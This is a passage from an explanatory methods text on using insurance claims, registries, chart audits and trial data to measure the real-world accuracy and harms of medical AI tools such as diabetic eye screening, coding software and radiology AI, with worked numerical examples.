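The most useful missing fact is when each hospital began using each tool, ward by ward if possible, with separate dates for scribes and coding software. Contracts and vendors' usage logs would give better dates than press releases. Researchers could then check whether coding rose more after adoption than it did over the same months at hospitals that had not yet adopted the tool. A coding tool's log might also show which diagnoses it suggested and which ones staff accepted, so researchers could trace an individual anaemia code to the software.

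Laboratory values would show whether the high-growth hospitals were undercoding in 2022. If the true rate of anaemia at those hospitals was 12.3% all along and they coded only 4.0%, then 8.3 of every 96 women without the code had anaemia. A sample of 400 such women from 2022 should then contain about 35 with haemoglobin below the agreed threshold. If the hospitals had been coding every case, the sample should contain almost none. Hospitals already hold these results, so the check would cost little. The researchers would need to confirm that hospitals tested similar shares of women in both years, because laboratory data also miss anaemia that nobody tests for.

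Chart audits would deal with the cases that a single blood test can't decide. Reviewers should use criteria that insurers and hospitals accept in advance, and should not know the hospital, the year, whether the hospital used AI or whether the patient had the code. The audit should compare adopters and non-adopters, each before and after the adoption date. About 100 coded charts from each of these four groups would be enough to estimate the share of valid codes to within 10 percentage points. If that share fell from 80% to 20% only at the adopters, the insurers' case would be strong. If it was 20% in all four groups, hospitals in general would be coding this diagnosis loosely, and AI might only have increased the amount of loose coding.

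## Handling outcomes that the records do not contain

Chart review and error correction work when somebody examined the patient and wrote down what they found. For many people in a claims file, nobody did this, or the finding went into a different file. An analyst who counts these people as unharmed will undercount harm. The size of the undercount can't be determined from the claims alone, though they can sometimes be used to put bounds on it.

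### Why outcomes go missing

Some outcomes go unmeasured. A patient whose sight has blurred may not tell a doctor. If an AI eye scan wrongly clears a patient but her doctor sends her to a specialist anyway, the program's dangerous error harms no one and doesn't appear on any bill. These near misses matter because the next doctor may follow the same wrong advice.

Other outcomes, such as blood sugar values and retinal photographs, exist as data but don't reach the bill.

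Health insurance claims may also leave out eye exams, because many Americans have separate vision insurance and some pay for exams themselves. Lieng, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2024), in *Teleophthalmology provides earlier eye care access for patients with newly-diagnosed diabetes*, followed 968,846 Americans through insurance claims. They warn that the claims may miss eye exams outside a patient's plan, and that billing data don't routinely capture loss of sight.

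Patients also leave the records when they change insurers. Only 21.8% of the people in that study had five years of follow-up, partly because the data ended in 2020, too early for anyone diagnosed after 2015 to reach five years. But about 54% of the patients were diagnosed by 2015, and only about 40% of those stayed for five years. The rest changed insurers, died or otherwise dropped out, which is a serious problem when the harm is an eye disease that develops over years.

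Finally, a harm may go undiscovered. Early retinopathy usually causes no symptoms, and a false all-clear gives the patient a reason to skip the exam that would have exposed the mistake. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that retina specialists never see the patients whom a screening program clears, who may be 85–90% of those screened.

In each of these situations the claims file contains no claim for eye disease, exactly as it would for a healthy patient.

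Analysts could ignore the gaps if the patients with missing outcomes were like the rest. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when, among patients who are alike in everything the records contain, those with missing outcomes fare no better or worse than the others. That assumption is often doubtful. For example, someone who loses their sight may lose their job, and with it the insurance plan whose claims the analyst is reading. Lieng's team made the standard assumption that when patients left the data was unrelated to when they would have had an eye exam, but analysts can't confirm this from the claims.

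*Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) looked at who returns after a screening. Doctors in Pennsylvania read the photographs without AI and recommended a follow-up visit after 3,121 screenings. Patients completed a visit within 180 days in 32.3% of these cases. The share was 46.8% when the photographs showed severe retinopathy and 31.6% when they showed none, so the patients who returned were sicker than the full group. Patients who often missed other medical appointments were less likely to return, and they may well have had worse-controlled diabetes, which would bias the returning group in the opposite direction, toward healthier patients.

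Severity no longer predicted follow-up once the team adjusted for other factors, such as earlier eye disease and how soon someone contacted the patient. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that good patient and clinic records can explain some of the difference. But the team could count outside visits only if they appeared in the health system's own records, so some of the patients counted as lost had probably seen an eye doctor.

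### A worked example with 10,000 scans

Suppose a group of clinics screens 10,000 people with an AI eye scan. These invented numbers show what the records can and can't establish:

| AI result | Patients | Later eye exam on record | Disease confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,000 | 600 | 360 |
| Negative | 9,000 | 0 | Unknown |

The AI was right for 360 of the 600 positive patients who had an exam, or 60%. The other 400 positive patients had no exam. The share it got right among all 1,000 is therefore between 36% (360 / 1,000), if none of those 400 has the disease, and 76% (760 / 1,000), if all of them do.

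These limits require no assumption about who came back. They are 40 percentage points apart because 40% of the people who tested positive had no exam. Screening a million people would not narrow that gap if the same share still stayed away.

A narrower answer requires an assumption about the patients who did not come back. Suppose the program also grades each positive result and the clinics keep the grades. Of 300 patients with a severe grade, 240 came back and the exam confirmed 216, or 90%. Of 700 with a moderate grade, 360 came back and the exam confirmed 144, or 40%. If the patients who stayed away resembled those with the same grade who came back, applying each percentage to its whole group gives 270 + 280 = 550 true cases among the 1,000 patients, or 55%. Under that assumption, the 60% confirmed among all patients who came back is too high an estimate for the whole group, because patients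 with severe grades came back more often.

The miss rate is the share of all diseased patients whom the program cleared. It cannot be calculated from these records, even with adjustment, because nobody examined the 9,000 patients who tested negative. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Jukić, Pavan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI eye screening has caught between 51% and 86% of cases in real-world use. If 600 of the positives truly have the disease, the table above would be the same for a program at the top of that range, which missed about 100 people, as for one at the bottom, which missed about 580.

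A few of the 9,000 would later see an eye doctor, often because their sight had worsened. Counting the cases found then that were already present at the time of the scan might give a minimum number of misses, but not a rate, because people with symptoms are far more likely than the others to have the disease.

In practice, screening also leaves some patients without a result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that 12–43% of photographs are unreadable when taken without drops to widen the pupil. Some programmes refer these patients along with the positives, which lowers the share of referrals with confirmed disease even though the AI did not classify them as diseased.

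### What happens after a real AI eye scan

*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy in the US* (Hutton, 2024) describes the closest thing to a national billing study, by Shah and colleagues. They searched the pooled health records of 62 American healthcare organisations for billing codes and found 3,440 AI eye scans. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a cross-sectional retinal scan that eye clinics use, followed 7.74% of the AI scans and 5.53% of other remote imaging scans.

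The AI may have found more disease, or it may have flagged more healthy people. The clinics that used it may also have been better at getting patients to an eye doctor in the same organisation, where the records would show the scan. More than 80% of the AI patients were in the South, compared with 40% for other imaging, so the comparison is partly between different health systems. Jukić and colleagues go too far in calling this result a higher rate of "OCT confirmed disease detection", because the code records only that someone took the scan, not the result.

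One provider's records can miss much of the care that patients receive elsewhere. Dow and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, studied 279 patients in the San Francisco Bay Area with a positive AI result. Within 90 days, 69.2% had seen an ophthalmologist, but only 35.5% had seen one at the university's eye institute. An analyst with only the institute's records would have counted about half of the patients who got care as lost to follow-up.

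In the same study, reported follow-up was three times as high with AI as when people read the photographs (35.5% and 12.0%), but these figures include only visits to the institute. If patients in the earlier, human-read programme went elsewhere more often, the advantage of AI was smaller than reported. That programme also ran for 18 months from September 2019, so it included the first year of the pandemic, when many people avoided clinics.

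Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, reviewed this study and five others:

| Setting | Patients referred after AI screening | Time allowed | Share who attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 144 | 2 weeks | 77.8% |
| US, Bay Area | 279 | 90 days | 35.5% |
| US, young people | 25 | 6 months | 64.0% |
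| US, adults in primary care | 92 | 12 months | 55.4% |
| Rwanda | 136 | 12 months | 51.5% |
| Thailand | 129 | Not specified | 89.1% |

The Bay Area has the lowest figure because the review counts only visits to the institute. It would have the third highest if visits elsewhere were included. Measured attendance also depends on the length of follow-up. In the study of American adults in primary care, it was 32.6% at three months and 55.4% at twelve, so a claims study that stopped at three months would have missed two-fifths of the visits.

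Pooling the six studies, Leigh and colleagues estimate that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03), but they call the evidence low-certainty. Some programmes added phone calls or text reminders, and three of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The Rwandan trial gives the clearest evidence on one possible cause of the higher attendance, which is getting the result immediately. AI assessed every patient, but some got the result at once and others three to five days later, after a person had also read the photographs. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second.

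If AI changes which patients attend, it also changes whose disease is recorded. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 referred patients at Johns Hopkins and found that AI screening was associated with more African-American patients reaching eye care. That is probably a benefit, but it can also raise the amount of recorded disease, as any effective screening program does.

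In a larger study now under way, described in a 2025 protocol, Nagy, Westlund and colleagues plan to use many databases to trace the order in which patients have AI, remote and in-office screening. They define an in-office exam in two ways because some databases don't record whether the provider was an eye specialist. Their analysis of screening order will include only patients with three years of continuous records. This avoids counting people who left a database as unexamined, but it also excludes anyone who died or changed insurers in that time.

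None of this shows whether patients kept their sight. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* uses a model to estimate the chance of severe vision loss within five years, rather than following screened patients. Doctors can't ethically leave advanced retinopathy untreated to see what happens, so the model relies on older trials that had untreated groups. Leigh and colleagues note that economic models of AI screening also lack good real-world figures for how many patients attend follow-up.

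### Appeals against denied care

Insurers use algorithms to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, a process called prior authorisation. A wrongful denial is hard to find in claims, because a treatment that never took place produces no bill. Critics therefore often look at appeals instead. Like the follow-up exams in the eye example, appeals provide a second review of only some cases.

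KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that private Medicare Advantage insurers had fully or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

The insurer reversed 81.7% of the denials that were appealed, but only 11.7% of denials were appealed. If every reversal corrected an error, the appeals establish errors in 9.6% of all denials (0.117 × 0.817), not about 80%. If every denial that the insurer upheld was correct, the overall error rate depends on the 88.3% of denials that were not appealed. It was 9.6% if all of those were correct and about 98% if all of them were wrong.

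The appealed cases are unlikely to be typical. Doctors have more reason to appeal when the treatment is expensive and the case is strong, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. On the other hand, a frail patient may give up on a good case. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had, because the doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

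A random sample of denials avoids the bias introduced by who appeals. In 2022, the HHS Office of Inspector General reported on a sample of 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below KFF's 82%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different years and use different standards. Even so, 13% of 3.2 million denials would be about 400,000 a year.

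A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how misleading the reversal rate can be. The plaintiffs say that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short nursing care. They put the tool's error rate at 90% because patients win more than nine in ten appeals, but they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Judging from those figures alone, the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

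The figures from KFF and the inspector general don't separate denials that involved an algorithm from those that didn't. To judge the algorithm, an analyst would need to know which requests it handled, what it recommended and whether a person changed the decision. Appeals also can't reveal wrongful approvals, since patients don't appeal when the insurer agrees to pay.

### Ways to recover missing outcomes

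Each remedy recovers only some of the missing outcomes:

| Remedy | What it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Death records | Deaths outside hospital or after a change of insurer | Every harm short of death |
| Laboratory and image feeds | Results that claims show only as a billed test | Patients whom nobody tested |
| Patient surveys | Symptoms, care elsewhere and reasons for staying away | People who don't answer, and harms they haven't noticed |
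| Specialists re-reading stored photographs | Disease that the AI overlooked in the picture | Disease that the picture doesn't show |
| Eye exams for a random sample of negatives | An estimate of the miss rate | Very rare misses, and sampled patients who don't attend |

Death records are often the cheapest to add, and they matter most for AI that looks for strokes or lung clots. They would be of little use for eye screening. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* cites England's national records of people certified as sight-impaired as a source for loss of sight. Recording near misses requires a log that stores the AI's advice beside the doctor's decision.

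Re-reading photographs is a good first check because nobody has to call patients back. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, had a specialist re-read the images from their trial. They estimated that the AI had caught 100% of the cases and correctly cleared 78.9% of the other patients. The 100% is based on fewer than 25 cases, since the AI flagged only 25 young people and some were false alarms.

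To estimate the miss rate in the example above, the clinics could invite a random 450 of the 9,000 people who tested negative for a full eye exam. If all of them came and nine had the disease, the clinics would estimate that the program missed about 2% of the 9,000, or 180 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 340. If 600 of the positives were true cases, the program would have caught about 600 of 780 cases, or 77%, with an interval of about 64% to 88%.

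Because 400 of the positives didn't come back for an exam, the number of true cases among the positives could be anywhere from 360 to 760, which widens the range to about 51% to 90%. The clinics might therefore do better to spend part of the money on finding those 400 people.

Some of the sampled patients won't attend either. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports a study that largely avoided this problem by planning an eye exam for everyone, whatever the AI found. Of 1,791 patients, 1,716 had the exam, including 1,046 who had no retinopathy. Assuming that all of the missing 4% had retinopathy, rather than none of them, raises the share of patients with the disease by only 4 percentage points. Some of the missing 75 left before an ophthalmologist could see them, which suggests that many of the patients were already in hospital. Clinics that call apparently healthy people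 back for another appointment can expect many more to miss it.

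## Checking the records against registries and trials

Registries and clinical trials often hold better data than claims do on the same patients, which can save analysts much of the work of recalling patients and reading charts. Comparing the two sources patient by patient gives error rates for the claims codes. With trial data, analysts can also check whether those errors would have changed the trial's result.

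### Finding the same patients in two sources

*Linking clinical trial data with real-world data for enhanced clinical evidence generation* (Meinecke, Diaz-Decaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to match records. Deterministic linkage accepts a pair of records only if they agree exactly on identifiers, such as a national identity number or a combination of birth date, sex, hospital and admission date. Probabilistic linkage gives each matching field a weight and accepts a pair if the total score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the true pairs but also links more records that belong to different people. Organisations that aren't allowed to exchange names can each convert the name, birth date, sex and postcode into an encrypted token and compare the tokens.

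How well trial participants can be linked to their records depends mostly on the country. A follow-up of a vaccine trial in four Nordic countries used personal identity numbers and captured almost all outcomes over 14 years. In the United States, 10,994 participants in another vaccine trial agreed to let researchers link their data to insurance claims, but the researchers could match only 4,242, or 38.6%, because Americans' records are split among many insurers.

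A false match gives a patient somebody else's medical history, which adds false cases and hides true ones. A missed match is harmless if the analyst drops the patient and the remaining patients are typical. But if the analyst counts unmatched patients as having had no hospital stays, a study that matched 38.6% of its patients would miss roughly three-fifths of the stays. Unmatched patients also tend to differ from matched ones. For example, uninsured people never appear in claims.

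In the vaccine study, the vaccine and placebo groups looked alike after matching, apart from a modest difference in diabetes (21.9% and 18.1%). Random assignment made this likely, since the chance of a match shouldn't depend on which injection someone received. A comparison of AI users with non-users lacks this protection, because hospitals that buy AI may treat patients with different insurers. Meinecke and colleagues recommend comparing matched with unmatched patients every time, and note that no regulator or consensus standard sets a minimum match rate.

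Once the records are matched, researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the earlier stroke table, the claims matched the expert reviewers' findings for 5,128 of 5,194 people, or 98.7%. But most people had no stroke, so assigning strokes at random in each source, at the same rates, would produce 95.4% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is 0.033 / 0.046, or about 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Swapping the two sources gives the same kappa, so it can't show which of them is wrong.

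### What a registry can get wrong

Hospitals usually choose whether to join a registry, and those that join may give better care than average. Hospital staff often enter the data on their own patients. In *Surgery for acute cholecystitis in severely comorbid patients*, a study of gallbladder surgery, the researchers thought that missing registry entries most likely meant missed complications. The registry's entries for patients' other illnesses also agreed poorly with their medical records, except for diabetes.

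Some registries ask patients about complications instead. *Reliability of patient-reported complications following hip or knee arthroplasty procedures* compared patients' answers with surgeons' notes. Patients who reported no complication were nearly always right, but reports of specific complications had very low sensitivity and positive predictive value.

A registry can also have the same weaknesses as claims. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* describes a study of head and neck cancer surgery in which chart review found 544 adverse events and the administrative data recorded 195. Claims and a national surgical registry both recorded major complications accurately, but were worse than the charts for minor ones.

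A better source may show more cases than billing records because someone looked harder for them. For *Unexpected discrepancies in hospital administrative databases*, researchers at three French hospitals checked all 1,909 thyroid surgery patients for complications. They found damage to the nerve that controls the vocal cords in 6.7% of patients, compared with 2.4% in the hospital codes. About 84% of the coded cases were real, but the codes missed 70% of the true cases. Some of the missed cases may have been too mild to be noticed in ordinary care, so better coding wouldn't have captured them.

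### Surgical complications in claims and in a registry

The largest of these comparisons is *A comparison of clinical registry versus administrative claims data* (2012), by Lawson and colleagues. They matched 117,752 surgical patients from more than 200 American hospitals to their Medicare claims and looked for complications within 30 days, including infections, blood clots and heart attacks. Depending on the complication, hospital claims contained 27% to 78% of the cases in the registry, and 48% to 84% of the cases in the claims were false positives by the registry's standard. When the researchers added outpatient claims, they found slightly more true cases and many more false ones.

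At the bad end of that range, about five in six coded complications do not appear in the registry. Some may be real complications that the registry missed or defined more narrowly, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. An AI tool that prevented a third of real complications could look almost useless in these claims.

Records that contain false cases can also make effects look larger. *Postoperative complications following colectomy for ulcerative colitis*, a study of bowel surgery, found the same risk factors in administrative data as in chart review (old age, emergency admission and other illnesses), but the administrative data exaggerated their effects, possibly because hospitals code sicker patients more thoroughly, so their complications are more likely to be recorded. The codes were more accurate for severe complications, which matter most in a safety study.

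Deaths are much easier to count than strokes or major bleeding. *Comparing Claims Data to Stroke and Bleeding*, the heart-device study mentioned earlier, found that fewer than 60% of the coded events were real, whichever outcome or definition it used. The deaths in its registry, however, closely matched Medicare's records. The study concludes that claims should not be the only source of data on stroke or major bleeding after a device reaches the market.

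### Trials with two counts of the same events

Records with high error rates can still give a correct comparison. Trials are a good test of this because an expert committee has often adjudicated each event, and researchers can repeat the analysis using claims for the same patients.

The CoreValve trials compared a heart valve that doctors insert through a catheter with open-heart surgery. Researchers matched 600 of 750 patients in the high-risk trial to Medicare hospital claims, and 1,005 patients, or 60.5%, in the intermediate-risk trial. Most of the others had private Medicare Advantage plans. Meinecke and colleagues give the main results, where a hazard ratio below 1 means fewer events with the catheter valve:

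| Trial | Outcome | Hazard ratio, trial data (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, claims (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Death within a year | 0.84 (0.65–1.09) | 0.86 (0.66–1.11) |
| Intermediate-risk patients | Death or stroke within two years | 1.08 (0.79–1.48) | 1.02 (0.73–1.41) |

The agreement is close, but this is a fairly easy test. Medicare records deaths well, and deaths also count towards the combined outcome in the second row. All four intervals include 1. Coding errors that are equally common in both groups usually push a ratio towards 1, so claims are more likely to reproduce a finding of little difference than a finding of harm.

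The other outcomes were a harder test of the codes. In the high-risk trial, treatment effects from claims were similar to the adjudicated results for kidney injury, repeat valve procedures, brief strokes that leave no lasting damage, and pacemakers. They differed more for full strokes, bleeding and cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood. In the intermediate-risk trial, the effects were similar for every outcome, including stroke. The difference between the trials could be due to chance, because there are few strokes among 600 patients. Strom, Faridi and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Administrative Claims to Assess Outcomes and Treatment Effect*, concluded that claims may be able to replace adjudication for deaths and certain procedures, but are less suitable for other outcomes.

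Faridi, Tamez and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for the DAPT trial, which tested longer treatment with anti-clotting drugs after a patient receives a stent. In *Comparability of Event Adjudication Versus Administrative Billing Claims for Outcome Ascertainment*, they matched 1,336 patients aged 65 or over to their billing claims. Kappa between the claims and the trial's adjudication committee was 0.73 for heart attacks, 0.52 for strokes and 0.49 for bleeding. Claims and the committee identified deaths equally well. Specificity was high for strokes and bleeding, so the low kappa doesn't mean that many patients without these events had codes for them.

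ASCEND, a British trial of aspirin and omega-3 supplements, shows that removing many wrong reports can leave a comparison between groups almost unchanged. Participants reported their own events by post, and reviewers confirmed only about three-quarters of the heart attacks and strokes. According to *Comparison of the Accuracy and Completeness of Records of Serious Vascular Events*, review reduced the number of people with a serious vascular event from 753 to 658 in the aspirin group and from 835 to 743 in the placebo group. The reductions were almost equal, at 95 and 92, so the risk ratio barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Participants didn't know which pill they were taking, so the two groups had no reason to report events differently.

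That balance can fail even in a trial. *Ascertaining Nonfatal Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that one way of using insurance claims made a treatment look more effective than central adjudication did, with event rates of 14.6 in the treatment group and 18.0 in the control group. The claims missed some true events, and the true events they did capture showed a smaller difference between the groups than central adjudication did. But the claims also included false events, which were more common in the control group and made the total difference larger.

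Claims-based studies of AI will rarely have blinding or random assignment, and a documentation tool can directly change how often an event gets a code. The successful trial comparisons therefore support using claims to count deaths and some procedures, but they give weaker support for counting strokes or bleeding among AI users. *Comparative outcomes of balloon-expandable versus self-expanding transcatheter aortic valves*, a German study that used only administrative data, found less bleeding but more strokes and pacemakers with one type of valve. The CoreValve results suggest that the pacemaker finding is the most trustworthy of the three. The German researchers ask for confirmation in adjudicated data.

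### How a registry exposed a faulty device

Doctors often reach the heart through an artery in the groin and then seal the hole with a closure device. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) describes automated monitoring of a national heart-procedure registry to check one of these devices, Mynx, which was already under suspicion when the monitoring was set up. The researchers matched 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received other closure devices.

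| Outcome | Mynx | Other devices | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42–1.78) |
| Bleeding at the puncture site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10–1.62) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13–1.34) |

The difference amounts to roughly 300 extra vascular complications among the Mynx patients. The first alerts appeared within 12 months of data, and all of them recurred in a separate group of 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015.

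The registry improved on claims by recording which device each patient received, which a claim normally doesn't, and by defining the complications in advance. Even if claims had named the device, codes with the 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity used in the earlier example would have shrunk the relative risk from 1.59 to about 1.32. Transfusions are hard to miscode, but many patients need one for reasons unrelated to the puncture, and these background cases also pull the ratio towards 1.

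Later evidence is mixed. *Femoral Artery Closure Devices vs Manual Compression During Cardiac Catheterization* also found more haematomas (pools of blood under the skin) with Mynx than with two rivals after procedures to open the heart's arteries. *Comparison of MynxGrip vascular closure device and manual compression*, a randomised trial of one Mynx model, found no significant difference from pressing on the artery by hand. However, all the major complications occurred in the MynxGrip group, and they were too rare for the trial to rule out a modest increase.

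Registry alerts can also point to the wrong cause. *Data extraction and longitudinal trend analysis network study*, an earlier five-hospital study from the same line of research, found that vascular complications were about twice as common with a competing device, Perclose. One hospital accounted for most of the excess, so the problem may have been how its staff used the device. An alert about an AI product needs the same check for whether one site accounts for most of the excess. Monitoring doesn't always produce alerts. Majithia, Matheny and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Safety of Aspiration Thrombectomy Catheters*, applied the method to devices that suck clots out of arteries and had no alerts in 33 months.

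### Computer-aided mammography

The closest precedent for today's medical AI is software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved early commercial versions in 1998 as a "second reader" to support the radiologist, according to *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors*. Medicare paid for the software, and claims showed that its use was spreading.

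Claims could show that clinics used the software, but not whether radiologists read mammograms better with it. Teams led by Joshua Fenton and Constance Lehman tested this with mammography registries and linked cancer records. A mammography registry records the radiologist's conclusion, and a cancer registry shows which women turned out to have cancer, including those whose mammogram the radiologist had called normal. From the two, the teams could calculate the sensitivity and specificity of the readings. They found no gain in accuracy with the software.

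Claims alone could mislead. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Without the software, radiologists call back 950 women and find 42 cancers. With it, they call back 1,150 and still find 42. The claims would show 200 more women having follow-up tests, which might look like more thorough care. Only the linked data would show that the radiologists missed eight cancers both times and that all the extra tests were on women without breast cancer.

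Such software may fail to help if it marks so many harmless spots that radiologists learn to dismiss its marks, or if some radiologists look less carefully where it marks nothing. Newer programs can be much more accurate, so the old result doesn't predict how they will perform. It still means that payment and rapid adoption are poor evidence of benefit. The shared billing codes described earlier make it hard to use claims to repeat the comparison for newer programs.

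### Assess-AI and the radiologist's report

The American College of Radiology (ACR) now runs a registry for AI itself, called Assess-AI. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that the college introduced it in late 2024 and that four health systems were fully live, with dozens more joining. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit the AI's results, details of the scan, patient demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report. Participants are again volunteers, and they pay $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of sites and radiologists. Hospitals new to the college's registries also pay a one-time $500 registration fee.

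The college's 2026 technical framework, summarised in its *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026), measures how often the AI's result agrees with the radiologist's report. Software at the hospital removes identifying details and sends the data to the college. A language model reads each report and answers a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull. The registry compares that answer with the AI's result. The registry covers 12 tasks, including bleeding in the brain, lung clots, neck fractures and breast density.

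Each hospital sees its agreement rate beside the national rate for the same product. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a drop in agreement caused by a scanner upgrade, which staff could trace by sorting the results by scanner and software version. Staff can also open individual disagreements and view the image, the report and the AI's result together. The data can be incomplete, and *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a screen that lists cases where the hospital sent an AI result without the matching scan details or report.

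This fills much of the gap left by claims, since it records the product, the version and the result. But a language model infers the answers from reports, without a radiologist labeling them, so the college calls them "surrogate ground truth". The report can also be wrong, and the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing it.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 head scans show bleeding. The AI finds 450 of these and raises 475 false alarms. The table compares radiologists who judge each scan independently with radiologists who lean on the AI:

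| | Independent radiologists | Radiologists who lean on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds that both miss | 10 | 30 |
| Bleeds the AI finds but the radiologist dismisses | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms the radiologist accepts | 0 | 95 |
| Agreement between AI and report | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| AI's sensitivity, judged by the reports | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |

The radiologists in the right-hand column agree with the AI more often, but they miss more bleeds and wrongly diagnose 95 patients. A comparison with the national rate wouldn't reveal these errors if radiologists elsewhere also rely on the AI. Reviewing only the disagreements wouldn't reveal them either, because the 30 shared misses and the 95 accepted false alarms count as agreement.

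The language model adds a smaller error. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest scan reports for 18 abnormalities and compared the results with the dataset's existing labels. The two agreed 96.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.884. Radiologists who reviewed 97 of the disagreements sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 and against it in 25. In *Med-AR* (2026), seven language models agreed strongly with one another on most kinds of finding, but shared errors can go undetected, according to the paper.

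*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines how such errors distort the measured performance of imaging AI, and how the distortion varies with the disease's prevalence. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports describe a rare finding, and the language model labels all 200 correctly but mislabels 1% of the others as positive, adding 98 false cases. An imaging AI that catches 90% of the true cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the other scans would then appear to catch only 62% of cases. If 2,000 of the reports described the finding, it would appear to catch 87%.

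Agreement rates may soon matter more. The American College of Radiology's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* describes a pending petition that asks the FDA to exempt some software from premarket clearance if its maker commits to monitoring it after sale, and expects Assess-AI to play a part in that monitoring. If the FDA grants the petition, hospitals should also have radiologists re-read a random sample of cases where the AI and the report agreed, without seeing either result. Claims can help find problems that both the AI and the radiologist missed. For example, a scan that both called clear is worth a second look if the patient has a code for a lung clot two weeks later.

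### Designing the check and deciding when to stop

Lawson, Louie and colleagues, in *Using both clinical registry and administrative claims data*, note that clinical data are more valid than claims but can burden the hospitals that collect them. It therefore makes sense to collect clinical data for a sample and use claims for everyone else, provided the sample can show when the claims are too unreliable.

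The number of true cases in a group equals the number of coded cases, times the PPV, divided by the sensitivity. The ratio between AI users and non-users is therefore:

true ratio = ratio in the claims × (PPV in users / PPV in non-users) × (sensitivity in non-users / sensitivity in users)

Estimating these four quantities requires two samples from each group. Charts of randomly chosen coded patients are used to estimate the PPV, and true cases from a source that doesn't depend on billing, usually a registry, are used to estimate the sensitivity. Because coding accuracy varies so much between hospitals, both samples should cover many of them, as well as each major version of the AI.

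Suppose the claims show no difference between the groups, and the PPV and sensitivity are both 80% in each. The size of the samples determines how far the true ratio could still be from 1:

| Coded charts per group | True cases from the registry per group | 95% range for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.82–1.22 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.91–1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.94–1.06 |

These ranges leave out chance variation in the claims, so the true ranges would be wider. If regulators want to rule out a 20% increase in complications, 100 of each is too few and 400 is a reasonable minimum. For a complication that affects 1% of patients, finding 400 true cases takes a registry with about 40,000 patients in each group. Few research teams could read that many charts, so without a registry the sensitivity estimate is usually the weakest part of the check.

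The analyst should set the stopping rule before seeing the results. A sensible rule is to stop relying on claims alone if the corrected range, including chance variation in the claims, extends past the largest increase in harm that the study is meant to rule out. Suppose the claims show equal complication rates, but the PPV is 80% in users and 70% in non-users, and the sensitivity is 60% in users and 75% in non-users. The true ratio is then 1 × (80 / 70) × (75 / 60), or about 1.43, which is a 43% increase that doesn't appear in the claims.

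The rule should apply to each outcome separately, so a study might keep using claims for deaths but stop using them for bleeding. It should also cover patients whose records could not be linked. If those patients could plausibly have enough extra complications to push the result past the limit, the analyst needs to find some of them before drawing a conclusion.

A very low PPV is itself a reason to stop. At the 16% implied by the worst complication in Lawson's first study, reviewers would need about 8,400 charts per group to estimate the PPV with the same relative precision that 400 charts give at 80%. It is usually simpler at that point to read the chart of every coded patient and use the claims only to decide which charts to open.

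## Building a fair comparison

Even accurate counts of harm in both groups don't remove confounding, because AI users and non-users may differ in other ways that affect their health.

### Who gets the AI

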